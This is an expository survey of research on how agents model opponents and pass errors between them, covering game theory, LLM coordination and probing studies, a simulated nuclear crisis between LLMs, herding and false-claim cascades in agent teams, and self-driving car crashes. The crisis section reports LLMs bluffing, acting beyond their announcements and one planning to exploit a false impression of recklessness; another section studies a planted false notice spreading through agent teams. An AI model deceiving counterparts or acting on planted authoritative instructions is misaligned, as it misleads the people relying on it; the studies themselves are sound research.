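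In a 2024 study by Ryan Liu and colleagues, language models overrated human rationality, despite having learned from an enormous amount of human writing. The study tested several leading models on a large set of choices that people had made between gambles. The models' predictions were closer to the choices of someone who always picks the higher expected value than to the real choices. People tend to assume the same rationality when they interpret someone else's choices, and the models' inferences from such choices closely matched human ones. Newer models may predict people better.

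### How far to trust a model of the opponent

An agent needs to use its model of an opponent to exploit the opponent's weaknesses, but if it relies on the model completely, it can play badly when the model is wrong. In 2007, Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling worked out a compromise for poker programs. They solved a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability *p* and can do anything the rest of the time. A higher *p* means the program relies more on its model.

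The method is easier to follow in rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Suppose the program's model is that the opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The modified game then has these solutions:

| Trust in the model (*p*) | Program's strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Worst average loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
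| Below 2/3 | All three equally often | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The middle strategy keeps two thirds of the gain from always playing paper and removes two thirds of the worst possible loss. Johanson and colleagues found similarly favourable trade-offs in poker, where a program could become much harder to exploit by giving up a little of what it would win from the modelled opponent.

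### Noticing a deception without understanding it

An opponent may also know how an agent models it and use that knowledge to mislead the agent. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) studies this using the interactive POMDPs described earlier, with agents that reason to different depths. Each agent can represent only opponents that reason less deeply than it does. To represent a deeper opponent, it would have to model how that opponent sees it, which the hierarchy of levels does not allow. A shallow agent's list of possible opponents therefore leaves out any deeper opponent it faces.

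One of the test games is a repeated ultimatum game, in which a Sender makes offers and a Receiver accepts or refuses them. A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how a deeper Sender can manipulate a shallow Receiver. Each round has 1 unit of money to divide, and the Receiver believes there are two kinds of Sender. A random Sender makes each of the nine offers from 0.1 to 0.9 equally often, whatever the Receiver does. A responsive Sender never lowers its offer after a refusal. The Receiver should accept any offer from a random Sender, because refusing gains nothing, but should refuse low offers from a responsive one.

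The real Sender is neither random nor responsive, and can work out how the Receiver's beliefs will change. It offers 0.4, the Receiver refuses, and it then offers 0.3. A responsive Sender would never do this, so the Receiver becomes certain that the Sender is random. From then on, the Sender offers 0.1 in every round and the Receiver accepts.

Bayes' rule does not change the Receiver's belief here, because the Receiver has already ruled out the only alternative to a random Sender. A random Sender has about a one in 3.5 billion chance of making ten offers of 0.1 in a row, but every other sequence of ten offers is just as unlikely.

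Alon and colleagues give the shallow agent a separate check, which compares what it observes with what it would observe if its beliefs were right. A random Sender would offer 0.1 about once in nine rounds, and the Receiver would earn 0.5 per round on average. Ten offers of 0.1 fit neither expectation. The Receiver still can't tell what kind of Sender it is facing, but it has detected that its model of the Sender is wrong. It then switches to a policy that does not depend on that model, such as refusing every further offer.

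That policy costs the Receiver money too, but it can deter the Sender. Suppose 20 rounds remain and the Receiver will start refusing after five low offers. The Sender earns 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 if it exploits the Receiver, and about 20 × 0.5 = 10 if it keeps behaving like a random Sender. A Sender that can foresee the Receiver's reaction therefore earns more by making fairer offers.

The other test game is pure conflict. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, and only one player knows which. The other player has to infer the table from the informed player's moves, so the informed player can try to mislead. In both games, deeper opponents exploited agents less when those agents had the new defence, and the payoffs were more equal.

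The defence depends on how sensitive the check is. If the check has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each round, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 rounds with an honest partner. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive check could help to explain suspicious or conspiratorial thinking in people. Their setup also assumes that a shallow agent's beliefs go wrong only when someone deceives it. In other settings, an anomaly may have an innocent cause, such as the bad weather forecast that led to A's surprise at B's detour.

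### Choosing the same word

Unlike the agents in these games, language models don't have explicit lists of hypotheses that a researcher can inspect, so researchers usually have to infer how a model represents another player from what the model does and writes. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, had pairs of language models try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player had a profession. In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon chose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle", which each player saw in a random order. The instructions always told both players exactly who knew whose profession, so choosing the right word depended on how they used this information.

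| Condition | What the players know | Expected word |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Each knows the other's profession | "stitches", which suits both |
| Asymmetric | The tailor knows that the other is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | "scalpel" |
| Zero knowledge | Neither knows the other's profession | "bicycle", which suits neither |

In the asymmetric condition, the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric, and the tailor should realise this. The surgeon should expect the tailor to take this into account.

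Each of 14 language models played 90 games with a copy of itself. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, picked the expected word almost every time in both the symmetric and asymmetric games. Most of the others did so in fewer than half of the symmetric games and in about 20% to 30% of the asymmetric ones. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6% of the time. In the zero-knowledge games, most models almost always failed unless they were told to think about what the other player knew, and even then most succeeded only 10% to 30% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without that instruction.

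Rocca and colleagues then looked for errors in the reasoning the language models wrote during failed games. In the asymmetric condition, the player who knew more usually caused the failure, by choosing its own word or the shared one. The most common errors were misstating or ignoring what the other player knew. One language model playing the tailor wrote that the surgeon knew the tailor's profession, although it had been told the opposite. In the zero-knowledge condition, the most common error was projection. A language model playing a carpenter chose "sawdust" because a stranger might use the same logic, and overlooked that the stranger had no reason to think of carpentry. The two kinds of error often occurred together.

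The language models also failed many games in which they had correctly tracked what both players knew. In the symmetric condition, some invented goals that were not in the instructions, such as choosing an original word. Asking for written reasoning tended to reduce lucky matches on words other than the expected one, but only the most capable language models offset this by finding the expected word more often.

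The study is better evidence of the kinds of errors than of how common they are. There were only ten scenarios, so each language model played ten games for each combination of condition and prompt. Three successes in ten games are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only large frontier system in the test. It also wrote the scenarios, so the expected answers may reflect its own word associations. It classified the errors too, and Rocca and colleagues did not formally check its classifications against human ones.

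The expected answer is also debatable in the zero-knowledge condition. A tailor and a surgeon can both see that "stitches" goes with "fabric" and "scalpel". If both choose it for that reason, they win, but the study counts this as an accidental match. Nobody has yet tried the task on people, so it is not clear that they would settle on "bicycle". Playing with a copy may also have made the task easier, because copies are likely to share associations. Two different language models might have the same trouble that the Overcooked agents had with people.

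### When a good estimate does not lead to a good choice

A language model may lose such a game because it has a wrong model of the other player or because it fails to use a good one. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tried to tell these causes apart by examining the internal activity of three open language models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

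In the simplest game, a language model and an opponent repeatedly choose between actions A and B. The language model is given the payoffs and all earlier moves, but not the fixed probability with which the opponent plays A. Just before the language model answers, the researchers record the activity of one of its middle layers, a long list of numbers. They fit a *probe*, a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. They choose the weights that bring the total as close as possible to the opponent's true probability in one set of games, then test the probe on other games. If its estimates are still close, the layer must contain information about the opponent.

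Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's estimate an internal belief, though they note that it need not be a belief in the philosophical sense. They compare it with the estimate the language model gives when asked. The probes were more accurate than the stated answers in four of five tasks, including inferring a hidden card in poker. For the fifth task, guessing a secret word, the researchers had to use a cruder kind of probe.

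A probe might do some of the inference itself, so the researchers also fitted a similar formula directly to the payoffs and the history of moves. This formula estimated the opponent's probability of playing A almost as well as the probes did, because counting the opponent's past moves is enough for that. The probes did clearly better at finding the game's equilibrium and at telling two types of opponent apart, where the formula did no better than chance. The language models themselves must therefore have done some of the inference for these harder quantities.

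The researchers then calculated the payoff each language model would have received by making the best response to its internal belief. Suppose A yields 6 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while B yields 3 and 8. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A yields 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 on average, and B yields 4.5. A language model that plays A with probability 60% averages 4.68, so it would gain 0.12 by always playing A. Acting optimally on the decoded belief would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama, doing so would have achieved 96% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent.

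The 95% counts every gain, however small, and the language models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning. The payoffs were also random numbers, so in half of all games one action was better whatever the opponent did, and the player didn't need a model of the opponent. In the researchers' sample prompt, for example, B yields 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B.

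A bias toward the letter A caused some of the lost payoff. Llama often gave A a probability above 90% when A was the best response, but the probability it gave B when B was best was much lower and varied widely. The bias toward A persisted when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt weakened the bias and substantially changed the language models' choices, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs.

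The researchers also altered the internal activity directly, pushing it in the direction the probe associates with a different opponent. In the simple game, this moved the language models' play towards what they would do against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The information the probe reads therefore has only a small influence on the choice. Language models could also choose well without it. In one version of the game, Llama made the best response 94% of the time, although its activity revealed very little about which type of opponent it faced.

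In long games, Llama's internal belief about its opponent's type shifted by about the right amount in early rounds and by too little later. If one type of opponent plays A 63% of the time and another plays it 28% of the time, each A should multiply the odds that the opponent is the first type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. By round 10, the match between the language models' updates and Bayes' rule had fallen to less than half its initial strength. The opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to read from Llama's activity, and the moves in between were the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and the end and cheating in the middle.

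Newer systems did better. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outsiders access to their language models' internal activity, so the researchers relied on the beliefs these models stated. GPT-5.4 mini could have gained by acting on its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, showed little preference for a particular letter and gave more accurate estimates. The 95% figure therefore applies to older open language models that answer immediately, and is weak evidence about current agents that reason first. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found a similar gap between beliefs and actions in people.

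### Forecasts in a simulated nuclear crisis

The opponents in the simple game followed a fixed rule, whereas in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) both sides were language models trying to outwit each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Every turn, each player assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and the one that escalated further usually gained territory.

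The players chose from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw only descriptions, but each option had a hidden value between −95 and 1,000, which Payne used to score the forecasts:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (approximate) | 190 | 180 | 280 |
| Average size of error, in points | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Average of actual value minus forecast | −6 | −55 | +43 |
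| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed, and Gemini predicted more aggression. Claude had almost no overall bias, but when it underestimated an opponent, its prediction was 172 points too low on average.

These scores depend heavily on the scale. Confusing two neighbouring options, nuclear threats valued at 850 and 950, counts as an error of 100 points. Predicting that all forces would return to their starting positions when the opponent launched an all-out conventional war would also count as an error of 100 points. The language models also faced different opponents. Claude played GPT-5.2 when GPT-5.2 was at its most predictable, which may have made Claude's forecasts look more accurate.

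Some of the worst forecasts came in games with a deadline. In the nine games with only a 40-turn limit, GPT-5.2 was usually cautious and lost all four of its games against the other two language models. In the 12 games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight against them. Its typical peak of escalation rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900.

GPT-5.2's opponents knew about the deadlines but often failed to foresee the change in its behaviour. In one game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12. It took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve, and forecast a nuclear demonstration (250 points). GPT-5.2 chose a threat against cities (850 points) and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 of 20 but carried out only a conventional attack. Gemini concluded that GPT-5.2 was bluffing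 and forecast another conventional attack on turn 19. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes (725 points), which a random accident in the simulation raised to all-out nuclear war. In a third game, Gemini noted that repeated false alarms might hide a real attack, but still forecast only a threat.

Claude and Gemini had learned a pattern but not its cause. A player that always avoids escalation and one that avoids it until defeat is otherwise certain behave alike for most of a game, so the forecasters could not distinguish the two by their early turns. Given the deadline, they should have expected the difference to matter soon.

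It is hard to tell how much of the change was due to the deadlines, because the scenarios with deadlines also had higher stakes. Players in one were told that whoever struck first would probably survive, and players in another that defeat would destroy their government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate time pressure from the rest of the story. The number of games is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses had been split at random between the open-ended games and those with deadlines, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Payne also gives the same error figures for the open-ended games in one place and for all games in another, so they don't show how much worse the forecasts became under a deadline.

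### Misread intentions and accidents

GPT-5.2 also misread Claude's intentions. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but in 60% to 70% of its more drastic actions it went further than it had said. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Payne thinks that Claude went further on purpose, and that GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, projected its own values onto Claude. Claude's private reasoning often presented escalation as a deliberate choice, which supports Payne's view, though such reasoning may not reveal what produced the choice.

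The simulation included accidents to test how players would interpret them. When a player chose an action at the nuclear level, which included mere warnings, the computer had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps more extreme. Only the player whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

According to Payne, the opponents took these accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, for example, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had a consistent bias towards escalation. Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. However, the evidence is a handful of quotations rather than a count of how often each player considered the possibility of an accident. The instructions also encouraged suspicion, as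 one side's briefing described the other's leader as erratic, with a dangerously high tolerance for risk.

Whether it was a mistake to assume intent depends on the opponent. Suppose accidents happen 10% of the time, and a player deliberately goes beyond its announcement 60% of the time, as Claude roughly did at high levels. When such a player exceeds its announcement, the probability that this is purely an accident is

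0.40 × 0.10 / (0.40 × 0.10 + 0.60) ≈ 0.06

so blaming the player is reasonable. GPT-5.2 exceeded its announcements by a wide margin only about 10% of the time. For a player like that, the probability is

0.90 × 0.10 / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10) ≈ 0.47

and an opponent should take the possibility of an accident seriously. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with accidents, people often overlooked a partner's first defection, but their instructions had told them exactly how common accidents were.

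None of the language models told an opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the simulation prompted them to consider doing so. Some saw an advantage in staying silent. After one accident, Gemini planned to use the impression that it was more reckless than it was. An explanation might not have helped much, because the opponent couldn't check it and a player that had escalated on purpose could have said the same.

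## Experiments on errors passed between AI agents

In the simulated crises, the language models mainly misjudged each other. AI agents that work together can also adopt each other's mistakes about the world, as A did when it learned from B's detour. The Music Lab experiment showed how people follow earlier choices when they can see download counts. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted this experiment for 168,480 AI agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*.

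### Songs without listeners

Hashemi and colleagues made 48 new songs with a song generator, so that no language model could know them from its training, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. Each of 13 language models supplied 12,960 agents with different ages, genders, countries and musical tastes. An agent looked at the 48 titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each language model there were 17 separate worlds:

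- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw nothing of each other's choices
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents, who saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order
- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents, who saw the same counts with the most recommended songs at the top

The researchers used two main measures. Divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the songs' shares of recommendations in an influence world and those in the independent world. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds.

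Suppose there are only two songs, and agents who choose independently split evenly between them. If one song gets 90% in an influence world, the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

If the same song gets 90% in every world, unpredictability is zero, because influence always favours that song. If different songs win in two worlds, each song's share differs by 0.8 from one world to the other, and the winner depends on who happened to choose first.

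All 13 language models diverged from their independent choices under both kinds of influence. Under weak influence, their average divergence was about nine times that of people in the Music Lab, and under strong influence it was about four times. Under strong influence, a song's share differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between two worlds, more than the average song's share of 2.1%. About 57% of the recommendations in one world would have to go to other songs to match the other world (48 × 0.0239 / 2), compared with about 7% for two groups of agents that chose independently.

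Language models that reason before they answer were much less susceptible to influence. Models that answer directly diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence, and were nearly twice as unpredictable. Under strong influence, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Some of the herding therefore probably arises because popularity affects which songs an agent reads.

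### The first thirty agents

Hashemi and colleagues also compared two predictors of a song's popularity in an influence world. One was its share in the independent world, and the other was its share among the first 30 agents in the same influence world. The table gives the average correlations:

| | Independent choices, weak influence | Independent choices, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
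|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Language models that reason first | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Language models that answer directly | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Influence explains only part of the high correlations with the first 30 agents, because copies of one language model tend to make similar choices, so early and late agents would partly agree even if they saw no counts. The gap between the two predictors is better evidence of influence. It was largest for Gemma 3 4B, a small language model. Under strong influence, its first 30 agents predicted the later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while its independent choices hardly predicted the outcome (0.118).

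A herd that starts badly can still recover, so the researchers split the recommendations in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among language models, the correlation sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. A change near zero is not always a failure, because a world already close to the independent ranking has little to correct. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that longer runs might correct themselves.

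More capable language models herded less. The rank correlation between divergence and a standard index of capability was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. The 13 language models also differ in size, training and whether they reason first, so the correlations don't show which of these matters. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks to keep declining, but think that harder tasks, incentives and social pressure could increase it.

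The paper treats the comparison with people as only a rough benchmark. The agents read lyrics instead of listening to songs, had to choose exactly four songs instead of as many as they liked, and made recommendations instead of downloading. The layout also differed under weak influence, where people saw a grid of songs and the agents saw a list. Only a matched experiment with people could rule out these factors as the explanation for any difference between their results and the agents'.

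The gap between people and the language models may be larger than it looks, because people strongly prefer songs near the top of a list even when the order is random, and most of the models do not. Some of what looks like human herding under strong influence may therefore come from a habit of starting at the top.

### Are the agents herding or recognising an experiment?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (first posted September 2025, latest version 2026) audited 576 simulations of social behaviour among language models and found that 91.1% broke at least one of six methodological rules. One rule is that agents should respond to each other, or to an environment that other agents have shaped, rather than to totals a researcher supplies. Another is that agents should not know what the experiment is about, but six frontier language models worked out the purpose from the instructions in 65.2% of cases.

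The auditors repeated a herding experiment by Young-Min Cho and colleagues (2025), in which a language model answered a multiple-choice question and read a summary of how many other agents had chosen each option. In the auditors' version, the model joined a round-table discussion and had to infer the others' opinions from what they said. It changed its answer less often, and in some settings the herding vanished. Overall, the odds of changing an answer were 1.54 times as high after a summary as after a discussion. For example, an agent that changed its answer after 30% of discussions would change it after about 40% of summaries.

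According to the audit, the original herding was probably an artefact, but an odds ratio of 1.54 is modest support for this. The agents may also have learned the others' answers less precisely from the discussion than they would from a count, and even an ideal reasoner would give less weight to opinions it was unsure it had understood.

The design used by Hashemi and colleagues addresses part of the criticism, because their counts came from the choices of earlier agents in the same world. Agents therefore influenced what later ones saw. But each agent acted only once, saw only totals and never exchanged a message. This is realistic for a recommendation system, since online platforms display such counts, according to the audit, but less realistic for a team of agents that discuss their work.

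Hashemi and colleagues also do not report checking whether the language models recognised the Music Lab experiment. The audit found that newer language models recognise experiments more often, so if recognition caused the herding, more capable ones should have herded more, but they herded less. This is only indirect evidence against recognition as the cause, since a language model that recognises a test of conformity might also resist the crowd on purpose.

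The audit also criticises many supposed group experiments for prompting only one agent at a time. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, show when this is enough to predict a group's behaviour. They told a small language model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked whether it would share the post too. They repeated each question 200 times, then ran networks of 1,000 such agents. The single-agent answers predicted how far a post would spread and how many initial sharers it needed to reach most of the network.

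That success is unsurprising, because the agents had no memory and based their decisions only on the information in the prompt. But predictions based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared a post failed. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. The researchers also instructed agents to maximise engagement, which gave them a reason to share popular posts.

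### A false notice in a team

A song recommendation can't be wrong, so these experiments show copying more clearly than error. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tracked a claim that was definitely false. They gave the first agent in a team standing instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted another agent as having adopted the error if its output repeated or relied on the notice, but not if it rejected the notice.

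The experiments covered six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. In five, every agent eventually adopted the error, even in some teams with a reviewer. In teams arranged as a chain, the error moved forward one agent at a time. In teams with a central manager, it spread to everyone once the manager had adopted it. In two frameworks with a central manager, an error that started with the manager reached the whole team, while one that started with an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16% of the team.

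Xie and colleagues model the spread by assuming that each message from an agent that has adopted the error passes it on with probability β, so an agent that receives *n* such messages adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ. In teams where all agents hear each other, the best fit for β was 0.37. An agent then adopts the error 37% of the time after one message and 1 − 0.63⁴ ≈ 84% of the time after four. But all four messages may trace back to the same notice, in which case the agent is mistaking copies for independent evidence.

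By the formula, an error also grows at first only if β × ρ is larger than δ, the rate at which agents drop the error. ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which is *n* − 1 in a team of *n* agents who all hear each other. With five agents, β × ρ is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above the fitted δ of 0.025. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is zero, but an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues call their indicator a heuristic.

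They also argue that errors become harder to correct as later work builds on them. On average, the team had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when they intervened at step 2 and 3.9 when they intervened at step 6. But this measure counts only work done before the correction, so it would rise with any delay, even if late corrections were as easy as early ones.

The apparent source of the claim mattered a lot. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it almost never reached the team's final product in most settings, and the highest rate in any setting was 46.7% of runs. When they made the claim sound authoritative or urgent, it reached the final product in at least 76.7% of runs in five of the six frameworks. The notice in the first experiment probably spread so completely partly because it was in an agent's own instructions, which the agent had good reason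 to trust.

As a remedy, Xie and colleagues put a checking program between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. Depending on the setting, it looks up all, some or none of the uncertain claims, and adds a warning to any it passes on unchecked. It returns false claims to the sender for correction. The setting that used the least text kept the error out of the final product in 89% of runs on average. The strictest setting did so in 94% but used 2.7 times as much text. When each agent only reviewed its own output, the figure was 32%.

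The program's success depended on blocking false claims as well as detecting them. In a version that detected them but let them through, only 3% of runs avoided the error. The program also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves. A team without such a reference might do much worse.

### Chains that correct themselves

Errors can also shrink as they pass between agents. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tracked the mistakes that language models made on their own in 500 chains of two or three agents. Each agent wrote about a topic such as vaccines or black holes after reading all the earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and scored each from 0 (well supported) to 1 (unsupported), using reference facts and a language model as judge.

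In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. From one answer to the next, agents corrected 35% of the claims the researchers traced, weakened 19%, left 21% wrong and made 7% worse. They also deleted 11% and spoiled 4% that had been right. This helps explain why factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Part of the improvement seems to come from the order of the language models. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score (0.418) equals the average for the first position, and Llama 3 70B's (0.272) equals the average for the third, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama last. In a separate test of all six possible orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.33 to 0.34. Lower scores are better, so this still improves on GPT-5.3's 0.418 in first position, and reading earlier answers probably helped. But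 putting Llama last made the chains look more effective than they were.

The chain is the proposed remedy. A single agent that could consult retrieved documents made more unsupported claims than the chain, with a score of 0.33 or 0.35 (the paper gives both), but was more accurate, at about 0.80 or 0.82.

These agents wrote about well-known subjects, so later agents often knew enough to correct earlier ones. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the other agents may have had no way to find out where the data source really was.

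### Three reasons to repeat a mistake

Suppose agent B writes that a drug was approved in 2019, when the right year is 2021, and agent C repeats it. C could produce this same output for three different reasons. It may have known the right year but trusted B too much, it may have already learned the same wrong year in training, or it may not have known the year and had no way to check.

An experimenter can tell these causes apart by first asking C without showing it B's answer. If C answers 2021, B's answer must have changed C's answer. If C answers 2019, it already had the same false belief. If C can't give a year, but gives the right one when it has a reliable document, it lacked the means to check B's answer.

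Hashemi and colleagues summarise two 2026 studies relevant to excessive trust. Jiaming Qu and colleagues found that peers who agree on a wrong answer do more harm than peers who agree on a right one do good. Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo tested ways to make 23 language models less conformist, and found that these generally also made the models less willing to accept correct answers from peers. When a model could derive the answer, reasoning improved both its resistance to wrong answers and its acceptance of correct ones, but the trade-off remained on hard science questions and short factual ones. Distrust is therefore a poor substitute for a way to check answers, as is self-review, which gives an agent no new evidence.

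Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested what happens when a whole team has the same wrong information. Their teams, built on three Qwen language models, answered questions that required facts from several documents. The researchers inserted a factual error into either the input that the agents shared or one agent's input. Averaged over six team designs, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when the error was shared, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. Some of this difference arises because a shared error directly misleads more agents. But when only one agent has the error, the others also have correct information they can use to overrule it.

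Yu and colleagues traced the error by running each question with and without it. Another language model scored how much each agent's input and output differed between the two runs, and they used these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes errors on. In a simple chain, if one agent passes on 60% of an error and the next passes on 50%, 30% reaches the end. Combining such estimates along all the paths through a team predicted which conditions would be most affected, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for predicting the final output directly from the inserted error.

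They then used this kind of analysis to choose one agent in each team to receive retrieved documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over teams without retrieval, and the teams used 16% more text. They inserted no errors in this test, so it shows that evidence helps a team answer questions but doesn't show whether evidence can remove an error that has already spread.

Language models can share errors that nobody inserted. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, independent wrong guesses would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found in 2025 that models'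 mistakes become more alike as their capability rises. Even if more capable models copy each other less, they may therefore still make more of the same mistakes.

Shared errors make a majority vote less useful. Suppose three agents each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or about 10% of questions. If they all get the same questions wrong, the majority is wrong on 20%, and the second and third agents add nothing.

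Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that agents record the evidence and source behind each belief, so that others can check whether agreement rests on independent evidence. With such a record, others could see that four messages all came from one false notice. The record would help less with a false claim that three language models had each learned in training, because none of them would have got it from another.

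## Records of deployed systems

After a collision, investigators have to infer what each driver expected from what happened. This is easier with self-driving cars, because their software explicitly forecasts the movements of other road users and engineers can look up the forecast afterwards. In the United States, companies also have to describe safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and several of their filings concern a wrong prediction about another vehicle.

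### The bus that did not yield

In February 2016, a Google self-driving car in Mountain View, California, moved to the right side of a wide lane to prepare for a turn. Sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way, so it stopped, let some vehicles pass, and began to edge back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph. A bus was approaching from behind at 15 mph. The car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield, because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. The bus did not yield, and the car hit its side. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, describes the collision in *Scenes from the streets* (2016).

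Google's car was right about where the bus was, and presumably about where it was going, but wrong about how the bus driver would decide. The driver's decision model was unknown to the car, which relied on a general expectation about who gives way. The driver may have had the same problem with the car, since Google guessed, without testimony from the driver, that the driver had assumed the car would stay put.

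The car also had a little time to detect its mistake. *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash* (Shepardson, 2016) reports that it struck the bus three seconds later. If the bus held its speed, it covered about 20 metres in that time, while the car moved less than 3. When a bus isn't slowing down, that is evidence that its driver doesn't mean to yield.

Google replayed the incident and thousands of variations in a simulator, then changed the software so that its cars predict that buses and other large vehicles will yield less often than smaller ones. This corrects the estimate for a whole class of drivers but gives the car no information about what any particular bus driver has noticed or expects.

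### Wrong about the vehicle, not the driver

On March 23, 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph. The bus had pulled out from a stop in front of the car and then braked. Claims Journal (2023) reported that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable".

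Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains why one of its cars braked late behind an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. The car detected both sections at first, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus pulled out. The software assumed that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, even though the car could detect the rear slowing down.

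None of the three errors fits this case well, because the explanation doesn't involve anything the bus driver wanted or believed. It looks most like an inherited mistake, since a forecast about the front section was carried over into an estimate of the rear. But the same system produced both the forecast and the estimate, and it gave its assumptions too much weight relative to its observations.

Cruise updated all its cars two days later and filed a recall covering 300 of them. According to The Robot Report, Vogt argued that the problem was extremely rare because the fleet had driven over a million miles without a driver and had no other such collision. However, Cruise had introduced the faulty feature only on January 12, ten weeks before the crash, so miles driven before then are not evidence of how often it would fail.

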